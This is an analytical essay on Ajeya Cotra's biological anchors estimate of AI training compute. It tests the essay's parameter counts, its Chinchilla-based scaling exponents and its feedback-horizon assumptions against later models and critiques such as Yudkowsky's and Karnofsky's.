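- **Reactions.** People take about 250 milliseconds to react, and fighter pilots and the best video game players take closer to 100. If each pass produces one action, matching them takes 4 to 10 passes per second.

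The rest is multiplication and division:

**(1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass) × (0.1 to 10 passes per second) = 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second**

**10^16 FLOP per second ÷ (0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second) = 10^13 to 10^17 parameters**

The middle of the first range on a logarithmic scale is 10 FLOP per parameter per second, which would give 10^15 parameters. The Astral Codex Ten review uses this number. Cotra instead chose about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, because a model with fewer parameters needs less data, which gives researchers a reason to use more computation per parameter. The central estimate is therefore about 3 × 10^14 parameters, compared with about 10^11 for GPT-3.

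The result is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain, but this agreement is only limited reassurance because it is partly built into the calculation. Carlsmith's main method multiplies the number of synapses by their firing rate and by the FLOP per spike. Cotra's derivation then divides by a similar rate and a similar number of FLOP, which largely undoes the multiplication and gives a result near the number of synapses.

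The arguments from language and reactions don't depend on synapses, but they rely on a model needing only one pass for each word or action. Many recent models, though, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model had to produce 100 tokens of reasoning per second to work at a person's pace, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, it would perform 200 FLOP per parameter per second. A model with F of 10^16 would then have 5 × 10^13 parameters, a sixth of Cotra's central figure.

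Cotra acknowledged that the ratio is only a rough pattern in existing networks. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue performed a huge amount of computation with few learned values, such as how much a safe king is worth compared with control of the centre. Her genome anchor also assumes a high ratio, since its model needs the same amount of computation to run but has fewer than a billion parameters.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

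Mixture-of-experts models depart from the pattern in the other direction. Parts of the network consist of many separate blocks, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router chooses a few experts, and the rest go unused. Cotra mentioned one such model, Google's GShard, as an exception to her rule.

Since then, this design has become common among the largest open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about a trillion and uses about 32 billion. The comparison below with Cotra's central estimates assumes 2 FLOP per parameter used and four tokens per subjective second. It leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing each token with earlier ones.

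| | Cotra's central estimate | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 3 × 10^14 | 6.7 × 10^11 | 10^12 |
| FLOP per subjective second | 10^16 | 3 × 10^11 | 2.6 × 10^11 |
| FLOP per parameter per pass | 1 to 100 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Both models use fewer FLOP per parameter per pass than the bottom of Cotra's range, by a factor of about ten or more. If F were 10^16, a brain-sized model with Kimi K2's ratio running at four passes per second would have about 4 × 10^16 parameters, more than 100 times her central figure.

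That number probably exaggerates how much harder the model would be to train, because a parameter that the model uses for one token in 30 doesn't necessarily need as much data as one it uses for every token. The formula has a single P, and someone applying it to Kimi K2 could enter either the trillion parameters the model has or the 32 billion it uses for each token. If α is 1, the choice changes the number of feedback episodes by a factor of about 30. The formula was designed for networks in which the two numbers are the same.

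### What it means if much smaller models do skilled work

The larger discrepancy in the table is in overall size. Kimi K2 has about 300 times fewer parameters than Cotra's central estimate and performs nearly 40,000 times less computation per subjective second. Even the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 FLOP per second, is about 40 times higher than Kimi K2's rate.

Cotra knew that small models could be useful. In 2020 she described TabNine, a program that completes code as a person types. It used a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, which its developers had trained further on two million files of code. Microsoft had a similar service based on a model with only 0.37 billion parameters. She thought such programs were already slightly helpful for routine coding, and that models of this general kind could eventually perform or speed up more than 5% of the valuable work people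 do.

Newer models can do much harder tasks. DeepSeek-R1 solved about 80% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students. In early 2026, Astral Codex Ten noted that the leading models could do tasks that take people hours, and were approaching tasks that take a full day. Developers generally haven't published the sizes of these leading models, so we can't use them to test the parameter estimate directly, as we can with open-weight models.

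One response is that the target is matching humans on all tasks, not just some. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but we learned almost nothing from that about how large a program would have to be to do everything people do. The brain also uses much of its capacity for seeing and moving, which a text model can mostly skip. But Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas a single language model can write software, solve mathematics problems and translate between languages. A small model becomes harder to dismiss as a narrow exception as it does more kinds of work well.

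Another possibility is that small models make up for their size by thinking for longer. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Kimi K2 would have to process about 56 million tokens to use that much, again leaving out the smaller parts of its computation. If it did an hour of human work with a million tokens, it would use about 2% as much computation as the brain. Longer thinking therefore closes part of the gap, but on many tasks most of it would remain.

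Developers can also compensate for a small model by training it on more data. The estimate of total training compute could then be roughly right even though the estimated model size is much too large, because the overestimate of size and the underestimate of data partly cancel. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's anchors fit reasonably well with how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it seems to have left to go. That judgement is about total compute, so it is compatible with a large error in P.

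The open-weight models are evidence against using 10^16 as a best guess of how much computation a model needs, at least for work done through text. They also make the lower end of the range more plausible than it seemed in 2020. They don't rule out that 10^16 would be enough.

### Whether the brain tells us anything about a different design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary debate with earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy so differently that the comparison is useless, and he expects the same to be true of computation. In his view, the only difference is that we know enough about energy to notice the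 problem.

He also gives reasons to think that a well-designed mind would need less computation than the brain. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, so the brain can't perform many steps in a row and relies on huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. A chip can perform billions of steps in a row. Fast sequential steps can reproduce the work of slow parallel ones, but the reverse is often impossible. Chips are also more precise than synapses, and imitating precise arithmetic with noisy parts is wasteful.

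Carlsmith would agree that the brain's figure isn't a minimum, but Yudkowsky objects to using 10^16 even as the middle of a wide range. He thinks that the computation required falls steadily as researchers learn more, at a rate nobody can graph, and that whoever builds human-level AI will get there by some route other than training a 300-trillion-parameter network in the way Cotra describes.

His example of a route that might need less computation was mixture-of-experts. He didn't expect it to succeed, and said he wouldn't have drawn attention to it if he had. Its spread since then supports his general point that researchers keep finding ways to use computation differently. But the change is modest, and he counted it as part of deep learning. Astral Codex Ten concluded in 2026 that the larger shift he had expected had not happened.

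The argument from energy is weaker than it first appears, because computation is a more sensible thing to compare with the brain, even if the comparison is rough. Developers have improved models fairly predictably for years by training them with more computation. Electricity helps only because it powers that computation, and a more efficient chip can do the same work with less electricity.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky concedes much of the criticism. He agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by brute-force training on the hardest tasks. He expects narrower systems to prove useful first, attract money and data, and gradually take on more, with no single decisive training run. He also agrees that a shortage of suitable training data could delay transformative AI, and that an idea from neuroscience could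 bring it sooner by removing the need for so much trial and error.

Karnofsky contrasts the method with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature and produce a best guess. Cotra's estimate leaves out influences that almost everyone expects to matter, so he uses it only to judge which dates would be surprising. On her projections, by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take an enormous amount of computation to attempt even once. They would also have had 40 years to find better methods. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. He puts the chance of its arrival at 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

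Yudkowsky anticipated a version of this reply. In his imagined debate, Open Philanthropy asks whether the calculation at least gives a soft upper bound, an amount of computation that would probably be enough. He answers that this assumes the method would work at all. He suspected that the GPT design, trained with the techniques of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, however large developers made it. His opponents object that he can't call the estimate uninformative and also call it too high. He grants that there is "some justice" in this, but says that the biological estimate reveals very little about dates and that his view that AI will come sooner is unrelated to it.

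Later results count against his doubt that the method would work. Astral Codex Ten reports that the scaling laws have mostly held since 2020, and models far smaller than Cotra's central estimate are much more capable than GPT-3. Nobody has tested his exact prediction, because the techniques have also changed, but it is now harder to argue that large neural networks were a dead end.

His objection is more damaging to Cotra's use of the numbers. According to the 2022 Astral Codex Ten review, she saw reasons to treat the single giant training run as an upper bound and reasons to treat it as a lower bound, and compromised by using it as a central estimate. Her median date therefore depends on the model size being about right, whereas an upper bound requires only that it be large enough. Even an upper bound would fail if the allowance for inferior software were too small. If the gap between models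 and the brain were a factor of 300, as the comparisons with kidneys and leaves suggested, a model would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP per subjective second to match a brain that performs 10^15, and 10^16 would be too small.

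## Estimating how many feedback episodes training needs

The next input is K × P^α, the number of feedback episodes it takes to train a model with P parameters. In text prediction, every token is a separate episode, because the training program can score each prediction as soon as the next token appears. Most of the evidence on how many episodes training needs comes from language models, where researchers have measured it most carefully. Cotra allowed a range of values for K and α, and used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 in a worked example. Epoch AI says she based her data requirements on a mix of machine-learning theory and experimental results.

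### Why a larger model needs more data

Two points are enough to fix a straight line, which has two adjustable values, its slope and its height. A curve with ten adjustable values can pass exactly through any ten points, measurement errors included, and still be badly wrong about the eleventh. Neural networks are less prone to this problem, but they too generally need more examples to train well when they have more values to set.

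A simple model of prediction error shows how quickly the need for data should grow. Suppose a model with P parameters trains on D tokens, and its error has three parts:

**error = E + A/P^m + B/D^n**

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, since nobody can always guess the next word. The second part comes from the model's limited size and the third from its limited data. Training compute is roughly proportional to P × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. At the best split, a small shift either way makes no difference to the error, which happens when m × A/P^m equals n × B/D^n. Solving for D gives

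**D = K × P^(m/n), where K = (nB/mA)^(1/n)**

The scaling exponent α is therefore m/n. If the error falls equally fast with size and with data, α is 1, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same for every model size.

Learning theory gives some support for α = 1. According to *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, data should grow in proportion to parameters for single-layer networks, and theorists have derived values of one half for both m and n for two-layer networks. The post notes that researchers dispute how far classical learning theory applies to deep networks, but still concludes that α is more likely than not to be 1.

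### The first measurements

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that data should grow more slowly than that. Dario Amodei, one of Cotra's advisers, was a co-author. The team trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, and derived two rules for how data should grow.

By one rule, a model with P parameters needs at least 5,000 × P^0.74 tokens of text to avoid overfitting, which means memorising the training data instead of learning patterns that hold elsewhere. A model eight times larger therefore needs about five times as much text. The exponent 0.74 is m/n, with m = 0.076 and n = 0.103 taken from a joint fit to size and data. When Kaplan and colleagues fitted the two separately, they got 0.076 and 0.095, whose ratio is 0.8.

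The other rule shows how to use a fixed compute budget efficiently. As compute C grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27, which makes α about 0.37. Following this rule means training very large models and stopping long before they have finished improving.

Cotra's values are close to those from the overfitting rule. For a model with 10^11 parameters, the rule gives about 7 × 10^11 tokens and her estimate is 1.1 × 10^12.

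Kaplan and colleagues also found that a large model reaches any given error after fewer tokens than a small one. This is compatible with the idea that larger models need more data. A large model learns more from each token, but if it's trained on too little text, the developer could have got the same result more cheaply from a smaller model. K × P^α estimates how much data makes a model of a given size worth its cost, not the minimum it needs to reach human performance, which nobody has measured.

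### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise using over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split between size and data in three ways. First, they trained models of each size for four lengths of time and found which had the lowest error at each level of compute. Next, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. For each budget, plotting error against size gave a U-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted the three-part error formula to all the results. The last column of the table is the growth in data divided by the growth in size.

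| Estimate | Best size grows as | Data grows as | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 0.37 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 1.04 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, error formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 1.17 |

These estimates imply that model size and data should grow about equally, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The error formula gives a slightly different answer from the other two methods, and its reported range for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, looks too narrow for a few hundred training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the data to check this result.

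Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It also beat GPT-3, which was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

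Hoffmann and colleagues trace their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a model does best if it reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and measured errors partway through, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Small models therefore seemed to need more data than they did, so data needs seemed to grow too slowly with model size. Most of the earlier models were also very small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relationship between compute and the best size bends slightly. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that, because of this bend, their own rule may still recommend models that are too large at high budgets.

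In the biological anchors formula, the correction increases the compute needed for training, because P is fixed by the brain and a higher α means more episodes. Yet Chinchilla showed that developers could get the same performance with less compute than they had thought. The formula doesn't capture this reduction, because it estimates the compute needed to train a model of a certain size, however capable smaller models become. Someone who applies the correction should therefore also consider lowering P.

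### What later work adds

Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest error from a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Developers also have to pay to run the model, so they often train a smaller one on far more text than this ratio suggests.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token and running takes about 2, so running Chinchilla would have used more compute than training it once it had processed 4.2 trillion tokens, three times what it trained on. A service with 100 million users who each use 1,000 tokens a day would reach that in six weeks. From then on, a model half the size would save more compute than its extra training took, provided the extra was modest.

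The ratio in a deployed model thus depends on how much its developer expects people to use the model, which makes the ratio a poor guide to K. If a forecaster took a ratio of 200 from such a model and kept P at 3 × 10^14, the estimate would rise to 6 × 10^16 episodes. But the developer used the extra data to avoid needing a larger model.

K is also hard to measure for a statistical reason. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when researchers fit a scaling law to models that all have the same number of tokens per parameter, as many have done since Chinchilla. Suppose m and n are equal and every model has 20 tokens per parameter. The error formula becomes

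**error = E + (A + B/20^n)/P^n**

The data then determine only the sum in brackets. Many combinations of A and B give the same sum, and K depends on the ratio B/A, so K could be almost anything. In practice m and n are close but not equal, so the problem is nearly as bad. Small errors in B/A also produce larger errors in K. If m and n were both a third, doubling B/A would multiply K by eight. Researchers can avoid this problem by widely varying the ratio of data to model size, as Hoffmann and colleagues did.

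### Putting in the numbers

With Cotra's values, a model with 10^11 parameters needs

**1,700 × (10^11)^0.8 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 episodes**

or about 11 per parameter. For her central estimate of 3 × 10^14 parameters, the same calculation gives 6.5 × 10^14 episodes, or about 2 per parameter. The ratio falls with size because α is less than 1. With α = 1 and 20 episodes per parameter, the brain-sized model needs 6 × 10^15, about nine times as many.

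Her line was a good guess for its time. For a model of Chinchilla's size, it gives 0.8 trillion tokens, a little over half of what Chinchilla used. The two estimates differ by a factor of nine for a brain-sized model, mainly because a small difference in slope grows over a long extrapolation.

A test of how much α matters has to change K too, because researchers fit the two together to existing models. People often leave K at 1,700 instead. The lines for different values of α then all meet at a model with one parameter, which needs 1,700 episodes, and spread apart over the more than 14 orders of magnitude in model size between there and the brain. Neither a line with α at 0.6 nor one with α at 1 fits Chinchilla, which used 1.4 trillion tokens. With K at 1,700, it should have needed only 5 billion tokens on the first line and 119 trillion on the second.

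The remedy is to make every line pass through a known model and refit K each time. Starting from Chinchilla, the number of episodes is

**1.4 × 10^12 × (P / 7 × 10^10)^α**

The brain-sized model has about 4,300 times as many parameters as Chinchilla, so we now raise 4,300, rather than 3 × 10^14, to the power α.

| α | K refitted to Chinchilla | Episodes, K refitted | Episodes, K left at 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
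| 0.6 | 440,000 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 8.3 × 10^11 |
| 0.8 | 3,000 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 6.5 × 10^14 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 6.0 × 10^15 | 5.1 × 10^17 |

After refitting, the highest estimate is 28 times the lowest. With K fixed, it is about 600,000 times the lowest.

A comment on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* shows how much the estimate can depend on α. The commenter started with 10^14 episodes at α = 0.8, then tried 0.3 and 1.6, roughly the limits of the values measured for different tasks. Scaling the logarithm directly, which amounts to holding K almost fixed, gave about 10^7 and 10^24 episodes. The commenter asked whether the post was arguing that such a wide range calls for a better forecasting method. The post's author replied no, the argument was that the horizon is hard to estimate even if α is 1. Lines through Chinchilla with the same exponents give about 2 × 10^13 and 9 × 10^17 episodes.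 That range is still wide, at nearly 5 orders of magnitude, but much narrower than the comment's 17.

Cotra noticed the same effect in her genome anchor, where uncertainty about α matters less because the model has only 750 million parameters and models of that size already exist. With lines through Chinchilla, changing α from 0.6 to 1 alters the genome estimate by a factor of about 6.

The estimate also depends on which known model the line passes through. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, so a line through it with α = 1 gives only 5 × 10^14 episodes. Chinchilla is a better starting point because its developers chose its ratio to be efficient, and their results suggest that GPT-3 was trained on too little text. But the extrapolation still goes far beyond the evidence, since the largest model used to fit the Chinchilla rule had nearly 20,000 times fewer parameters than Cotra's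 central estimate.

### Whether a law for words applies to long episodes

The rule holds up well across different kinds of text. Hoffmann and colleagues got similar results with another collection of web pages and with computer code. Kaplan and colleagues found that models trained on web text improved in parallel on books and Wikipedia. But all these experiments used episodes lasting a fraction of a subjective second. To apply the rule to a job with a horizon of a year, a forecaster has to assume that one year-long episode teaches a model as much as one word.

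A year-long episode could easily teach a model less than one word of text does. The next word is one of tens of thousands of possibilities, so learning which one was correct can give the model a lot of information. If the only feedback on a year's work is whether it succeeded, the model learns only which of two things happened, and K would have to be larger for long episodes than for text. But a year of work produces far more than that one result. A model that can learn from a written review, or from predicting what happens along the way, might need fewer episodes than the rule suggests.

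The exponent α could change too. Rough measurements from reinforcement learning experiments by Hilton and colleagues implied values from 0.25 to 1.5. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* attributes some of the variation between tasks to experimental error, since even a world-class team got the exponent for language wrong at first. If so, α might be close to 1 for all tasks, and most of the uncertainty about long tasks would come from K and H.

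A power law may also fail to describe the start of training. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, examined dozens of papers and concluded that a simple power law fits the middle of a typical curve but not the transitions at either end. On a long task, a model that never succeeds by chance could stay on the flat early part of the curve for very many episodes. Training on text first probably helps, because the model then starts the task with some of the skills it needs.

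### Where the episodes would come from

People couldn't supply enough long episodes. If each one lasted a year, 6.5 × 10^14 of them would take all 8 billion people alive about 80,000 years to live through. Even hour-long episodes would take them about 40 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Cotra's worked example concerns a much smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, that learns to pick up unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. With one-hour episodes it needs about 65 billion of them, or 7 million years of play. (Her printed calculation has 10^11 in place of the parameter count, but the total she gives, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, matches 3 billion.)

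Developers would therefore have to generate most of the episodes by computer and run them much faster than real time. In one approach Cotra describes, many copies of a model compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for several subjective years per episode. Alternatively, a model could spend a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel, which might take only hours of clock time, and a person could judge the result. But people could not judge every episode, because 6.5 × 10^14 verdicts at one minute each would take more than 5 billion years of full-time work. Developers would have to train a second model to imitate human judges and do nearly all the scoring, and any mistakes it made would become part of what the first model learned.

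They could also reuse episodes, but the Chinchilla experiments don't show how well that works, since none of the models completed a full pass through its dataset. When long episodes are scarce, the number of different episodes may matter more than the total the model processes, including repeats. The overfitting rule from Kaplan and colleagues is about the amount of distinct data, though again only for text.

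All these totals are for training in which every episode is long. If most of the training is on text, developers might be able to collect the remaining long episodes from real work, but they can't use the scaling laws for text to work out how many they would need.

The simulated world also takes computation to run, and the formula leaves this out. If the environment uses V FLOP per subjective second, the full cost is

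**(F + V) × H × K × P^α**

For text, V is close to zero because the environment is a stored file. Cotra expects environments to generally need much less computation than the model. This is plausible for a model as large as hers. An environment that used 10^14 FLOP per subjective second would add 1% to the computation of a model that uses 10^16. But if much smaller models are enough, the same environment could account for nearly all the computation. It would use almost 400 times as much as Kimi K2 does at reading speed. Using a smaller model therefore reduces total computation by less than the formula implies when the model has to learn in a detailed simulation.

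Some environments can't be simulated well, however much a developer spends. A developer can't speed up a clinical trial or find out by next week whether customers will renew a contract next year. Waiting uses almost no computation, so these episodes add little to the formula's compute estimate even though they might delay training by years. A commenter on Cotra's draft suggested that anyone who thinks data is the main constraint can keep her framework but replace its compute trend with a trend in developers' ability to gather data. So far, no one has measured that trend as thoroughly as the price of computation.

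## Choosing the horizon for work that takes people months or years

The remaining input is H, the feedback horizon. Cotra divided its plausible values, all in subjective time, into three ranges that each cover a factor of 1,000.

| Range | Lower end | Upper end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second | 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 32 seconds |
| Medium | 1,000 seconds | 10^6 seconds (12 days) | 8.8 hours |
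| Long | 10^6 seconds | 10^9 seconds (32 years) | about 1 year |

Within a range, every factor of ten is equally likely, so a horizon between 1 and 10 seconds has the same probability as one between 10 and 100 seconds. Her report misprints the lower end of the long range as 8.8 hours, which is the median of the medium range. If the long range started at 8.8 hours, its median would be about two months instead of a year.

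Cotra calls the boundaries somewhat arbitrary. The bottom of the range is close to the shortest horizons that researchers trained models on in 2020, and the top is longer than our ancestors took to grow up and have children. Compute is proportional to H, so moving from the short median to the long one multiplies the estimate by a million, whereas changing the scaling exponent from 0.6 to 1 multiplied it by only 28 once K was refitted to Chinchilla.

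The time a job takes is a poor guide to its horizon. For an AI that handles customer service calls, Cotra treats the length of a call as a conservative guess. She expects the true horizon to be much shorter, because much of the training would be spent learning to produce sensible English and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

A job's length also depends on what you count. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the system. Mistakes can also stretch a task that needs 20 operations to 80, so the observed length partly reflects the model's errors.

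### The argument for long horizons

Cotra's main reason for taking long horizons seriously comes from evolution:

1. To transform the economy, a model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do.
2. Gradient descent learns far less efficiently than people, and researchers are unlikely to design a much better learning algorithm by hand soon.
3. Developers therefore have to train the ability to learn. Researchers call this meta-learning: gradient descent produces a model that has its own, better way of learning.
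4. Evolution selected for this ability over generations that lasted months or years, so it may take about that long to tell which of two similar models learns better.

The argument uses evolution only to set the length of an episode. It doesn't assume that training would take as much computation as evolution did, which is a separate hypothesis in her report.

**Whether a model has to learn as efficiently as people.** Cotra pictured a model that either did a wide range of jobs or sped up research more than tenfold. Either way, it would face situations its training data didn't cover. For example, a new employee has to learn how an unfamiliar company works, and a scientist has to absorb ideas that nobody had a year earlier.

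But developers can train a model once and copy it. If a million people do a job, a model that needs 1,000 times as much experience as one person needs only a thousandth of what the whole workforce needed. Copying helps with common, stable jobs but does little for work that is different every time. By 2022 Cotra no longer thought the first transformative models would need to learn efficiently, because automating most AI research might be enough and there is plenty of code to learn from. The need for efficient learning is harder to avoid if the target is matching humans on all tasks, since humans can pick up a new job quickly.

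Gradient descent may need far more practice than people do to learn the same task. Professional video game players train for a few years, while DeepMind's StarCraft program played for 400,000 subjective years and OpenAI's Dota 2 program for 7,000. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Hilton and colleagues roughly estimate that a person could match a very large Dota 2 model with 100 to 1,000 times less practice. They expect a smaller gap for models that, like human players, have already learned useful things elsewhere.

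Readers of Cotra's 2022 post *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* argued about whether text is the right thing to count. One estimated that the senses deliver about a million bits per second, or 10^15 bits in 30 years. Another estimated that a token holds at most 20 bits, which means GPT-3 was trained on no more than 6 × 10^12 bits. By these estimates, a 30-year-old has taken in more than 100 times as much data as GPT-3, and GPT-3's training is equivalent to about ten weeks of human experience rather than 3,000 years.

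The first reader replied that most sensory data is redundant and that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, shows that our learning depends on it only up to a point. A third suggested that much of the training happens through evolution, before birth, though the genome is far too small to specify each of the brain's connections. The premise therefore seems right for networks that start from random values, but it is less secure for a model that has already been trained on much of the internet and has to learn one more thing.

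GPT-3 is some evidence that a model can gain some ability to learn without separate long-horizon training. OpenAI trained it only to predict text, which has a very short horizon. Yet when given a few examples of a task in its input, it could often continue the pattern with no change to its parameters. Cotra thought this evidence was weak, because most of the tasks would take a person less than a minute and involved nothing new.

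She also had an explanation for why nobody had built a model that learned harder things. By her formula, the model that picks up unfamiliar video games in an hour would have cost about $200 million to train in 2020, more than it would have been worth to anyone. Her explanation is reasonable, but it means that in 2020 there was little direct evidence for or against the premise.

Applying evolution's timescale to AI is the weakest step in the argument. An animal's generation lasts as long as it takes to grow up and reproduce, which has little to do with how long it takes to measure learning. Natural selection also depends on disease, strength and luck over a whole life, whereas a developer can test learning by itself, for instance by giving two models an unfamiliar game and comparing their scores an hour later.

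An hour may not be enough for every kind of learning. Cotra points out that people train dogs for months to guide the blind or herd sheep, and a model that learns games quickly might still be bad at mastering a profession. But in that case the horizon depends on the skill the model has to learn, not on the length of a generation, which Cotra called a "naive" default. Skills that take a long time to learn are a good reason to keep long horizons in the forecast, but not to treat a year as the best guess.

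### Ways to shorten the horizon

An expert's decision might take years to show results, but a model trained to imitate the expert gets a score as soon as it predicts the decision. The expert has already done the slow learning. The main limits are that someone has to record the work and that copying alone won't make the model much better than the people it copies.

Developers can also train a model to imitate another model. *KLong* (2026) used a leading model to generate thousands of long records of research tasks. The records were too long to train on whole, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces and kept the beginning of the task in each one. They then switched to reinforcement learning, with time limits that grew in stages.

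Human raters can reward a decision now because they expect it to turn out well later. Cotra compares this to children who do their homework for their parents' approval, although the benefit comes years later. Fewer ratings may be needed if judging a decision is simpler than making it, because a second model trained to imitate the raters can then be small. If data needs grow in proportion to parameters, a rating model a thousandth the size of the main model needs a thousandth as many examples.

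Smaller rewards along the way have a similar effect. In her interview with Filan, Cotra gave the example of making coffee. A trainer can wait for the finished cup or reward each correct step. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), the researchers could learn from about 0.2% of the model's attempts at hard problems when only the final outcome earned a reward, but about 95% when they gave partial credit. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, finds that developers are generally moving towards scoring individual steps as tasks get longer.

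Collecting more ratings doesn't correct a bias in them, so developers still need some real long-term outcomes to check the ratings against, though probably far fewer than they would need to train the whole model.

People deciding whether to sell a company can usually explain the decision as a chain of short steps. For example, they might say the offer is good because the company isn't worth more, and it isn't worth more because it would need many more customers. A developer could train a model on steps like these, have it combine thousands of them to reach a decision, then train it to produce that decision directly. The improved model would take better steps, and the developer could repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in roughly this way, by searching through many possible moves and then learning to predict what the search would choose.

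This only works if the task can be split into steps that make sense separately. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy to verify SWE tasks* thinks AI has done well on very long programming projects mainly because they can be split this way. The commenter expects weaker results on work that you couldn't hand to a huge team of people who each know little about the whole.

A model trained on short tasks might also learn to do longer ones. For example, a model that learns to add numbers of many lengths might learn the rule for addition, which works for numbers of any length. Cotra expected this for arithmetic and thought it might happen to some extent in other areas. People, after all, plan for outcomes more than a generation away, although evolution never selected them directly for that.

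*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. A small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on four-step tasks until it made no mistakes, completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Even when the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps, its accuracy after the fourth step was 68.8% on the eight-step tasks and 50.4% on the 16-step ones. The chance of getting four more steps right at 68.8% each is about 22%, close to the observed 25%, and the chance of getting 12 more right at 50.4% each is about 0.03%.

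A larger model might do better, and so might one trained on tasks of several lengths, the approach Cotra had in mind. But the result shows that perfect performance on short tasks doesn't guarantee success on tasks only twice as long.

Many developers therefore lengthen the tasks gradually. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained an agent to do online research using up to 75 rounds of searching and other tool use. An agent allowed all 75 rounds from the start did about as well early on as one limited to 25, then got worse as training continued. The researchers instead started with a short limit and raised it as the agent improved. This saves computation while the model can't yet make good use of long attempts, but the model still has to practise at full length eventually.

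A model needs few long episodes if the skills that take longest to judge are simple, like "keep going left". Cotra's real-world example was OpenAI's Dota 2 program, which played 20-minute games but had a two-minute horizon.

The developers reported different figures. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say a game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 actions. They normally used a three-minute horizon, and a skilled version of the program improved further when they continued training it with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, give a discount that corresponds to a horizon of 14 minutes. These horizons range from about a fifteenth to a third of a game.

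The program also had help from rewards for collecting resources and killing opponents, in addition to the reward for winning, and Berner and colleagues say these extra rewards were important. Hand-written rules set the order in which it bought equipment, which is part of long-term strategy. Hilton and colleagues point out that the discount is only an upper limit on the feedback horizon, because most of what the program was learning may have brought rewards sooner.

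Still, the program learned to plan further ahead than its training might suggest, since each adjustment traced errors back through only 2.1 seconds of play. Raiman and colleagues trained a second network to predict from the program's internal memory which buildings its team would attack. They found signs of plans 30 to 90 seconds before the program carried them out. So a model can learn some long-term behaviour from short pieces of experience, at least when rewards are frequent.

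Some jobs that can seem to take years consist of separate episodes that each need much less work. An investor who studies a new company for a few days and decides whether to buy a share of it has finished the work of one episode, even if it takes years to find out whether the decision was right. A model doing this job only has to run while it makes the decision, and the rest of the episode takes whatever compute is needed to simulate the company. If the model works for an hour and the result arrives a year later, it runs for about 1/8,800 of the episode.

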